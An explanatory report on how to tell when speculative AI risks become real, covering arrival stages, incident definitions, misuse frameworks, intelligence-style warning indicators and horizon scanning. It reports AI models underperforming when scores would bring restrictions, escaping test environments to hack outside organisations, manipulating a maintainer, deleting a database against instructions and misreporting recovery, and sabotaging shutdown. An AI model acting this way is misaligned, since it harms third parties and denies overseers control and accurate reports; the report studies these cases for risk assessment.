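# Detecting When Speculative AI Risks Become Present Operational Risks

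## What it means for an AI risk to arrive

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment tries to work out what harm AI systems could do, how likely that harm is and whether it has already begun. Much of the current work concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of data and can hold a conversation, write software, produce images or carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers, governments and the companies that build these models have described many dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting flaws in a hospital's software, or acting against its operators. Many of these dangers began as projections. Some have since affected real people, some have occurred only in laboratories, and some may never happen.

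A *risk claim* is a statement that AI will make a particular harm possible or more likely. The risk *arrives* when someone can show that what the claim described has happened outside a controlled test, to people who did not agree to it or to systems whose owners did not agree. Consent matters because companies hire people to attack company systems with AI, and a break-in the company agreed to is still a test. An unconfirmed story about an AI-run robbery may be true, but the risk has not arrived in this sense until someone confirms it.

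### The stages of arrival

An AI risk can be at any of five stages, which voice-cloning fraud illustrates. The risk is *projected* when there is only an argument for it, such as that software that copies a voice would let a stranger pass for someone's daughter on the phone. It is *demonstrated in a test* when a study supports that argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The risk is *attempted in the world* when a fraudster calls a parent using a cloned voice and the parent hangs up. It has *succeeded in the world* when a victim pays, as executives who sent millions to impostors have done. It is *routine* when banks encounter such calls so often that their staff treat them as an ordinary type of fraud.

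Which stage counts as arrival depends on what was claimed. The claim that criminals will try cloned voices comes true at the first attempt, while the claim that cloned voices will become a common means of fraud comes true only after many more cases. Harms also don't always pass through the stages in order. Some reach the public without being detected in testing, usually because nobody thought to run the right test.

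### Why a test result does not establish use

A capability test measures what a model can do under controlled conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For a misuse that looks possible in a test to happen in the world, someone must have access to a capable model, a motive, the other skills and materials the harm requires, and a reason to prefer AI to older methods.

Access is often easy. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing AI biology tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone could obtain them. But Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, so a strong result from it is weak evidence of what people without access could do. Motive varies even more than access. Very few people want to release a pathogen and a great many want money, which is probably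 one reason fraud is further along as an AI risk than bioterrorism.

The third condition, other skills and materials, is difficult to assess in the biological case. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Someone making a weapon would still have to acquire equipment, get hold of regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how much those barriers would hinder a novice. Researchers try to settle this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. Early uplift studies found small effects or none. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a bioweapon. This finding is real evidence of capability,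 though only under test conditions.

Political propaganda shows why the last condition deserves as much attention as the others. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda was nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda written by people, shifting opinion by 21.2 percentage points compared with 23. But getting material in front of an audience often costs more than producing it, and a propagandist who already has writers may gain little from AI. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. This is probably an undercount, since it excludes material that nobody recognised as AI-generated, but it still suggests that a model's ability to persuade does not lead directly to mass persuasion.

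Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. Tests can overstate usefulness and can also understate risk, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities does not prove that a model is safe. Outsiders who gave some models better supporting software found more hacking ability than the tests before release had. A human attacker can also step in where a model working alone would fail. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. When researchers tuned models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed.

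### Three kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use (misuse by people), malfunctions (unwanted behaviour by models) and systemic risks (diffuse social effects). Motive is relevant only to malicious use, where a person wants the harm. This matters for detection because an investigator has to look in different places depending on the kind of risk.

Misuse leaves evidence on the victim's side, in complaints, bank records and damaged computers, and on the perpetrator's side, in *usage records*, the logs an AI company holds of how people use its models. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete. Victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment, and a criminal can download an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters are free to copy, and run it where the developer can't observe its use. Even when analysts have the attack code, they may be able to conclude only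 that AI probably wrote it.

When a model misbehaves, investigations usually start with whoever was running it. For example, a model might invent a case that a lawyer then cites in a brief, or an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) might pass a user's private image to an outside service. Bengio and colleagues look for a propensity, meaning a tendency to use a capability harmfully, and for a setting that gives the system the access and permissions to do damage. They apply this approach to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Some models can now tell a test from ordinary use, so the harmful behaviour may disappear during testing.

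Diffuse effects may leave no single event to investigate. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it. No single missed tumour would have revealed that decline. Likewise, a graduate who can't find work because of AI looks like any other unsuccessful applicant, and only a comparison across occupations can link the missing job to AI. The "attempted" stage hardly applies to these risks, since nobody intends the effects. Their arrival has to be defined as a measured difference from what would have happened without AI.

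The boundaries are loose, as Bengio and colleagues concede. A companion chatbot that leaves some users lonelier may be working as its designers intended. The harm falls on individuals, but the pattern is visible only across many of them.

### Incidents and hazards

For single events there is a standard vocabulary, which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, divide events by whether harm occurred. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm must be of at least one of four types:

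- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as hazards, so the cloned-voice call is a hazard if the parent hangs up and an incident if the parent pays. Perset and Aranda also distinguish serious incidents, such as a death, and AI disasters, which disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the definitions of hazard and incident and proposes a standard form for reporting such events.

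In one respect, these definitions are too broad for judging a risk claim. The word "indirectly" covers fraud that would have succeeded just as well without AI. A count of incidents therefore measures how often AI had a part in harm, not how much harm AI added.

### Which harms are on record, and how often they occur

The table sets out what Bengio and colleagues found in evidence published before December 2025, and what they could not establish.

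| Risk | On record | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery | Payments to impostors; fake intimate images, overwhelmingly of women and girls | Frequency and severity, above all for extortion, sabotage and abuse imagery in schools |
| Influence and manipulation | Attempts to shift political opinions | Whether it works as well outside experiments |
| Cyberattacks | Use by criminal and state-linked groups; one intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work | Whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall |
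| Biological and chemical weapons | Expert-level results in tests | How far those results carry over to real weapons work |
| Unreliable output | False legal citations, medical misdiagnoses, financial losses | How reliable AI agents are, for want of standard tests |
| Loss of control | Deception and disabling of simulated oversight in laboratories | Whether such behaviour would carry over to real use |
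| Jobs | Declines for early-career workers in exposed occupations; no overall effect in Danish and US studies | Which workers use AI, and what new jobs it creates |
| Human autonomy | Weaker unaided skills; emotional dependence in a small share of users | Long-term effects |

One entry is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a supposedly secure internal environment.

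The right-hand column is the more troubling one. One well-attested case is enough to document a harm, but measuring its *prevalence*, how often it happens as a share of all the cases in which it could, requires a denominator, and few studies have one. A survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries did, and found that 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. OpenAI also had a denominator in its own records, and estimated that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. That figure does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress.

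For most other harms, the numbers come from collections of individual reports. The OECD builds one from news coverage, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the entries are probably only a subset of what happens. A rise in such counts may reflect more harm, more reporting or better detection. It is also unclear how to measure severity and prevalence, and Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a passage on the lack of evidence about this.

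### Acting early and waiting

Policymakers may have to decide how to respond to an AI risk before they have the data they need, because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, and may spend effort on a risk that never arrives, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

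According to the report's figures, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, when a study is published a year after its first experiment, the newest agents can complete tasks more than three times as long as the tested agents could.

In 2025 several AI companies took precautions against risks they had not confirmed. Anthropic's tests had not established that its Claude Opus 4 model was dangerous, but the company could not rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards to prevent it from helping with weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5. Both companies were responding to evidence from the "demonstrated in a test" stage. Waiting for conclusive evidence would have meant waiting for an attack. Early action also has drawbacks. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that refuses every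 question about hacking also refuses to help people who are trying to repair the software. Where a harm is mild, slow or easy to reverse, it may be better to wait until someone has seen it outside a laboratory.

Someone deciding whether to warn that a risk has arrived can raise a *false alarm*, by warning of a risk that has not arrived, or commit a *miss*, by failing to warn of one that has. Requiring less proof before warning reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both at once. A warning that a risk is *approaching* is a different claim. It is not false just because no harm follows, since people may have heeded it.

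An early warning gives people *lead time*, the time between the first usable warning and the first verified harm. A warning is usable if it is specific enough for somebody to act on, so a general remark that AI could be dangerous does not count. If researchers publish a specific warning in March and investigators confirm that the first victim lost money in September, the lead time is six months. This figure overstates how early the warning came if earlier victims kept quiet. If someone had lost money the same way in April and told nobody, the warning would have come only one month before the first harm.

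## Wording the risk claim and choosing its indicators

Lead time runs from a warning to the first harm that fits it, so nobody can calculate it for a fear as vague as "AI will be bad for computer security". People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about which attack was the first to fit. Before looking for evidence, an investigator has to turn the fear into a claim specific enough that a believer and a sceptic would reach the same answer from the same evidence.

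A risk claim needs five details to be checkable: who does the harm (the actor), what the AI contributes, who or what suffers (the target), what the harm is, and the date by which it will happen. "AI will make fraud worse" has none of them. A version with all five would be "By the end of 2027, a criminal gang will use cloned voices on live phone calls to take more than €1 million from customers of a single bank," which that bank's fraud department could check.

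When a risk claim names the actor, investigators know where to look for evidence. Most disagreements are about what the AI did, because "uses AI" can mean anything from correcting the spelling in a scam email to running the whole scam. Naming the target settles whether anyone consented. Specifying the harm sets a threshold for what counts, and the claim needs a date because without one it can never be proven wrong.

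A precise claim can fail even when the person who made it was right to worry. This would happen if the gang took €900,000 or spread its thefts over two banks. It usually helps to write several versions of the claim, some stricter than others, and to track them all.

Wording can matter a great deal in claims about loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. A claim that AI has escaped human control could therefore be true if it refers to deviations but false if it refers to strict loss of control.

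Official definitions differ just as much. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. The report also summarises a September 2025 US Senate bill under which a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction. Read literally, the bill's definition covers a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its user asked for one.

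### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) offer a way to organise the evidence about a misuse claim. They write the claim as a question about a system X and a malicious use Y, then ask whether X can do Y at all (plausibility), how well X does it (performance), and whether people use X for Y in practice (observed use).

A "Stage 0" comes before them, in which someone has to think of Y. Researchers can ask specialists, study misuse of earlier technology, work through published lists of risks, follow what worries policymakers or analyse where an important system is vulnerable. The framework cannot help with a danger that nobody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry's example is an AI agent with a synthetic voice and access to a radio, which might break into air traffic control channels. Someone has to think of this risk before anyone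 will test whether pilots would believe the voice.

**Plausibility.** Testers list the skills that Y requires, decide what would count as the system "doing" Y, and then try to get the system to do it, usually by red-teaming, in which people act as hostile users. One success is enough to show that Y is plausible, and even a near miss may be enough. For instance, a model that designs new harmless chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin, so that a model counts as capable if ordinary improvements after training would probably enable it to do Y.

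Failure is much harder to interpret. In one study, adding "Take a deep breath" to the request improved a model's performance, so some other phrase might reveal an ability that the testers missed. Employees who know that their company wants to release a product may also test it less rigorously.

**Performance.** Criminals will care about a system's quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, so a single success does not show that it is useful to them. Researchers can give the model a standard set of questions, run experiments with people, or measure uplift. Goldstein and Sastry show why uplift matters with a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but the students did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary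 search engine, so the exercise showed that the risk was plausible without measuring uplift.

Some experiments come close to real use. Two researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, to test whether someone could use AI to fake public opinion. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often than the human-written ones. This is better evidence than a laboratory could give, but researchers can't ethically take the next step of giving the model to a real propaganda group and observing the results.

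**Observed use.** The investigator looks at what people do with the system (the application), who they are (the actor) and how often they do it (the frequency). Any of these may differ from what the tests led people to expect. For example, researchers may worry about terrorists using a model to invent a chemical weapon. Investigators might find terrorists using it to plan the timing and location of an ordinary attack, or a state with few chemists using it to invent the weapon. Goldstein and Sastry also describe how American officials in the 1980s feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would let the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

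The evidence comes from companies monitoring their own systems, journalists, open-source investigators, and incident databases. The cases missing from these sources probably differ from those included, since competent criminals are harder to detect. Observations also go out of date, because a gang that found last year's model useless may adopt this year's.

Plausibility and performance both fall within the "demonstrated in a test" stage of arrival. Observed use covers everything after that, including both failed attempts and successful thefts, so an investigator who wants to know whether a risk has arrived has to separate them. The framework also mainly concerns people using AI and barely covers AI agents acting by themselves. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge this gap, which had become serious by 2026.

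### One fear, three arrival dates

"AI will carry out cyberattacks" could mean at least three things. The AI's role grows from one meaning to the next, while the actor, target and harm can stay the same or nearly the same.

| Claim | The AI's part | The person's part | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written tool | Helps write a program used in an attack | Plans and runs the attack | By 2025 at the latest; first case unknown |
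| Delegated attack | Carries out most of the steps | Picks the targets | 2025 |
| Undirected attack | Attacks a third party | None in choosing the target | April 2026, on what companies had disclosed by August |

The delegated attack has the clearest date, because in 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model did most of the work while people chose the targets. The AI-written tool almost certainly came no later than that, since a model doing most of the work in an intrusion would write some of the code. Criminals were probably using models this way well before, but code rarely shows who or what wrote it, so the record can give only a latest possible date for the first case.

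Undirected attacks had already happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which had seemed to be the first case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet from a testing partner's environment. Across those runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three outside organisations. The earliest run dated from April, and outsiders could not have known about the risk until about three months later.

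Whether these cases count depends on what "undirected" means. People had told the models to hack something. In one run, they gave Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and told it that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But nobody had chosen the three organisations as targets, and none of them had agreed to take part. The incidents therefore show that AI has attacked third parties whom no person selected, but they don't establish that AI will start hacking when nobody has asked it to hack anything.

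A forecaster who wrote in 2024 that "AI will carry out cyberattacks by the end of 2025" would have been right about two of these claims and wrong about the third. Critics and admirers of the forecast could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was correct.

### Indications and warning

Once the claim is settled, the next step is to list what people would see if it were coming true. Intelligence agencies call this "indications and warning". Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had shown that a war could begin without a declaration, and in about 1948 American agencies began to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting one. The idea spread to allies, including Canada. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, Canada's Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee wanted such a system early in the Korean War but ended up with a series of papers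 called "Imminence of War".

The fullest account comes from Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning from 1949. She wrote a classified handbook in the early 1970s, and a shorter public version appeared decades later as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002). Her central distinction is between an *indicator*, a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for war, and an *indication*, which is information that the step is under way. The American National Indications Center listed 123 types of action, including active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or ships. In an example from *Study in Indications Methodology*, that indicator became an indication when a Soviet Tu-95 aircraft flew over the US carrier *Constellation*.

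The same distinction applies to AI. An indicator is something investigators specify in advance and would expect to see if a risk were approaching or had arrived. An indication is documented evidence that they have seen it. Specifying indicators in advance matters because almost any odd event looks like a sign once people know what followed.

Grabo names three sources for a list of indicators. The first is logic and long precedent, which show the steps any attacker must take, such as issuing ammunition. The second is knowledge of a particular army's doctrine, which adds the details. The third and best is that army's behaviour in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in fighting, because if a crisis ends without fighting, analysts can't be sure which events were preparations. Someone compiling indicators for voice-cloning fraud could similarly start with what every fraudster needs (a recording,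 a phone number, a way to receive money), then study how fraud gangs operate, and then confirmed cases.

Patton (1959), in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, describes how the American system worked. He defines an indicator more strictly than Grabo does, as a major action the Soviets *must* take before they are ready to fight. He also wants separate lists for people in different positions. American embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice on an ordinary day that some subway stations had closed or that fire engines were missing from their stations. An indicator is of little use unless someone in a position to see it knows to look for it. That person might be a bank clerk in the case of AI fraud, or the engineer who reads the logs in the case of a misbehaving agent.

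Patton's colleagues kept card files and long paper charts, and a Watch Committee of senior officers reviewed the evidence every week. In a crisis, the committee could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour. The analysts looked for patterns, and no single item was meant to trigger an alarm. When one major indicator appeared, they told their sources to look for the others that should accompany it.

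Patton also sorted indicators into four phases, from long-range preparation to imminent attack. By Grabo's time most lists had dropped such phases, because real events repeatedly failed to follow the order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, more than three months before. All the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. An AI risk may not follow a fixed sequence either, so sorting its indicators into stages calls for the same caution.

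Grabo preferred to track evidence in a chronology. The analyst enters every report, rumour or odd event that might bear on the threat, with a note on its reliability, under the date when it *happened*, not the date when it was reported. This helps because information often arrives late in a crisis, as it did with the April 2026 intrusions, and an old event may then explain a newer one. A chronology also combines repeated reports into one entry. Grabo complains of situation reports that kept arriving with data the analyst had received 48 hours earlier.

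Even a major war crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full indicator list, and analysts detect a smaller fraction still. When the Soviet Union sent missiles and thousands of troops to Cuba in 1962, not even a rumour of the preparations inside the USSR reached the West. She writes that ticking off items has never produced a warning and never will, because somebody still has to judge what they mean together. She also gave little weight to a good record of all-clears. Things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no information could report "nothing unusual" every week and nearly always be right.

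The method suits only some AI risks. It assumes an adversary who decides to act and must then prepare. That describes a fraud gang or a state's hackers well enough, but not model malfunctions or labour-market disruption, which involve no such preparation.

### IST's indicators for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted indications and warning to loss of control in February 2026. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy specialists, and chose seven behaviours as indicators:

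- scheming: covertly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to follow its operators' goals;
- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings;
- deception: systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission;
- self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed;
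- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training;
- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing its safe behaviour after release.

Some AI risks are much easier to observe than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves unexpected network connections and strange permission requests. Identifying scheming requires a judgement about what the system was pursuing, and two competent people can disagree about the same log.

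The evidence then feeds into a warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What analysts have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
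| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm occurs at scale |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the current level. They wrote that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, but that all seven indicators had appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that some of the behaviours were appearing in products, where people often dismissed them as glitches. In August, the institute placed the summer's intrusions at Level 2.

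That rating is hard to reconcile with the scale. In one of the cases, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing agents' hacking skills with internet access switched on. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. IST's analysts matched this case to three indicators: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and three in one case are listed under Level 4. The analysts may have reasoned that the incidents were few and that this one did no known harm. If so, their reasoning was sensible, but they were relying on their own judgement instead of applying the scale.

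Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a similar case from 2025, in which a coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions, replaced the data with more than 4,000 invented user records and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. They match the incident to the indicators for deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. With those three indicators, as well as concealment and real damage, it meets most of the description of Level 4, yet it was a single mishap that people quickly contained.

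A deeper weakness is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count controlled laboratory experiments as indications, and most of the findings in their report come from experiments. In one of them, Palisade Research tested whether models would let a sealed-off test environment shut down in the middle of a task, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. The result is striking, but it doesn't show how often that situation arises outside the laboratory.

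Several research findings on one indicator are enough for Level 2, so the level can rise because researchers run more experiments, even if nothing has changed outside the laboratory. Isolated real incidents also give Level 2. The scale therefore doesn't distinguish a world with only laboratory results from one in which AI agents have broken into outside companies, which is the distinction that matters most to someone asking whether a risk has arrived.

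A scale could use two ratings, one for what tests have demonstrated and one for what has happened to people or systems that did not agree to it. Including experiments is reasonable because they come early, and a warning system that ignored them would give no warning until someone had been harmed. But experiments are evidence that a risk is approaching, which should be kept separate from evidence that it is already present.

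### What makes an indicator informative

The same report counts a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files as an indication. About 12% of the files contained security flaws. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the flaws as goal misgeneralisation because, in their view, the models were completing code and not pursuing secure software. But human programmers write insecure code too, and a model that had learned from their work would reproduce it. Analysts would expect to find the flaws whether or not loss of control was approaching, so finding them should hardly change their estimate of that risk.

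How useful an indicator is depends on the ratio of its *hit rate*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, to its *false-alarm rate*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An indicator that appears 80% of the time in both cases provides no evidence about the claim, even if it looks alarming.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what to do with these rates. Suppose that analysts give a claim a 5% chance of being true before they see any evidence (the *prior*), and that their indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Imagine 1,000 such claims. Fifty are true, and the indicator appears for 40 of them. The other 950 are false, and it appears for 95 of those. It has therefore appeared 135 times, and in 40 of those cases the claim was true:

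40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

One good indication has raised the probability sixfold, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true. People tend to expect a much higher figure because they remember the 80% and forget how many of the claims were false to begin with.

Now suppose a second indicator, with the same rates and independent of the first, also appears. It appears for 80% of the 40 true claims (32) and 10% of the 95 false ones (9.5), so the probability that the claim is true is 32 ÷ 41.5, or about 77%. A shorter method uses odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and each independent indicator that appears multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 10, or 8. One indicator gives odds of 8 to 19, and two give 64 to 19.

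Multiplying the odds is valid only if the indications are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one would not make the other more likely. Two newspaper reports of the same break-in are not independent. If the second paper copied the first, its story would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so it multiplies the odds by about 1 and leaves the probability at 30%. If the second reporter did a little checking, the factor might be 1.1, which gives 32%. An analyst who treated the two reports as independent would get 77%.

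| What the analysts find | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet; the prior | 5% |
| One indication | 30% |
| Two independent indications | 77% |
| Two reports of the same event | 30% to 32% |
| No indication after a proper search | 1% |
| One indication, with a perfect hit rate | 34% |
| One indication, with a false-alarm rate of 1% | 81% |

In the last two rows, where the claim starts out unlikely, raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% barely helps, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% helps more than a second indication would. It is therefore usually more useful to rule out innocent explanations than to try to catch every possible sign. The row for finding nothing applies only if somebody searched where the evidence would have been. Otherwise, finding nothing means very little, as the Cuban case shows.

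Counting the indicators from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also goes wrong when they aren't independent. When the coding assistant invented its user records, that one act was counted as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, though it should count about once. The intrusions of summer 2026 are closer to independent, since they were separate events involving models from two companies. But IST notes that they all took place with some safeguards off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet. Careless test conditions could explain much of what they have in common, so multiplying them together as if they were unrelated would overstate the evidence.

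The inputs are the weak point of the calculation. Nobody has measured an indicator's hit rate for something that has never happened, so the numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the hit rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90% and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 5% to 20%, one indication raises a 5% prior to between 14% and 49%. Grabo warned that statistical technique could make poor data in military intelligence look more accurate than they were.

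She still saw value in putting numbers on a judgement. In her experience, two analysts looking at the same crisis could put the chance of an attack at 60% to 80% and 10% to 20%, and vague language hid the gap. Having to give figures made them explain their estimates, and sometimes one analyst had never seen evidence that another thought vital. The rule also makes analysts ask how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong, which people seldom do unprompted.

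The two rates give a fairly quick way to sort the candidate indicators for the claim that AI will attack a third party whom no person selected. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Candidate indicator | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The number of cyberattacks rises | Little affected by a few cases | Common, for many other reasons |
| A new model solves harder hacking exercises | Very likely | Also very likely |
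| An agent's logs show connections to systems outside its task | Likely, if the company keeps logs | Occasional, through faulty settings |
| The victim's records match the developer's, and no person approved the target | Uncommon, since both must look and cooperate | Very rare |

A rise in attacks is nearly useless as an indicator for this claim. Better scores on hacking exercises belong in the record of approach, because they show that a model may be able to do what the claim describes. The matching records are close to proof, but an analyst who waited for them would miss most cases, because a small company may never notice the intrusion and a developer may never search its logs. The unexpected connections will produce more false alarms but also more leads. Patton's analysts would have used the two together, treating the first strange connection as a reason to ask the owner of the system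 at the other end to check its records.

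## Scanning for risks not yet on the list

An indicator list covers only the dangers its compilers thought of. *Horizon scanning* is an organised search for the rest, in which people look through a wide range of material for early signs of change and judge which deserve attention.

The conservation scientist Bill Sutherland took up the method after biofuel policies caught conservationists unprepared. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. As Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. They might have foreseen it if they had looked. Sutherland and his colleagues ran their first global scan in 2009 and have repeated it annually.

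### How a scan works

The conservation scan has five steps:

1. **Gathering.** Over several months, about 25 specialists search papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each anonymously submits two to five issues.
2. **Sorting.** The organisers compile the submissions, group those that belong together and circulate the list.
3. **Scoring.** Everyone anonymously scores each issue for novelty, plausibility and possible impact. The organisers keep about twice as many as they plan to publish.
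4. **Expert rounds.** Each participant investigates about five issues that other people proposed, usually outside their own speciality. The group then meets to discuss them, and everyone scores them again in private. The 15 with the highest scores go into print.
5. **Review.** Years later, somebody checks what became of those issues. Most scanning programmes never do this.

Scanning for new risks means looking for *weak signals*, such as a sudden rise in online searches about conjunctivitis, which might mean a new disease or a bad pollen season. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), nobody can be sure a weak signal meant anything until the trend has or hasn't appeared. Software can collect far more signals than people can, but it usually needs keywords, and choosing them requires some idea of what to look for. Judging the results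 is harder still. When researchers asked the AI assistant Copilot whether something was a weak signal, it listed possible risks without answering the question. A scanner that always did this would raise many false alarms.

Participants have the opposite weakness and tend to favour issues they already know. The organisers can ask everyone whether they had heard of each issue before and drop the familiar ones. They also rank issues by median score rather than mean score, which limits the influence of enthusiasts. If nine people give an issue 3 out of 10 and the person who proposed it gives it 10, the mean rises to 3.7 but the median stays at 3.

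The repeated private scoring comes from the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the group, and the extra rounds let people correct misunderstandings. But the method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has.

### Scanning applied to AI

Governments and international bodies now do a lot of this scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and lists interpreting early signals among the difficulties. In June 2026 Britain's financial regulator published its first scan of emerging technology. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA issues first Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) reports that the scan raises the possibility of AI becoming the main go-between for consumers and financial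 firms, which a bank could watch for.

Other results are too general to watch for. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), 192 scientists and technologists looked one and five years ahead and named gaps in governance as the dominant source of risk. The board describes the exercise as "not predictive", so nobody will be able to say in 2031 whether it succeeded.

The most detailed of these expert exercises is a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025. The experts worked from a list of 24 risks that earlier researchers had condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 published frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

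For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with written reasons, and could revise their own answers. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

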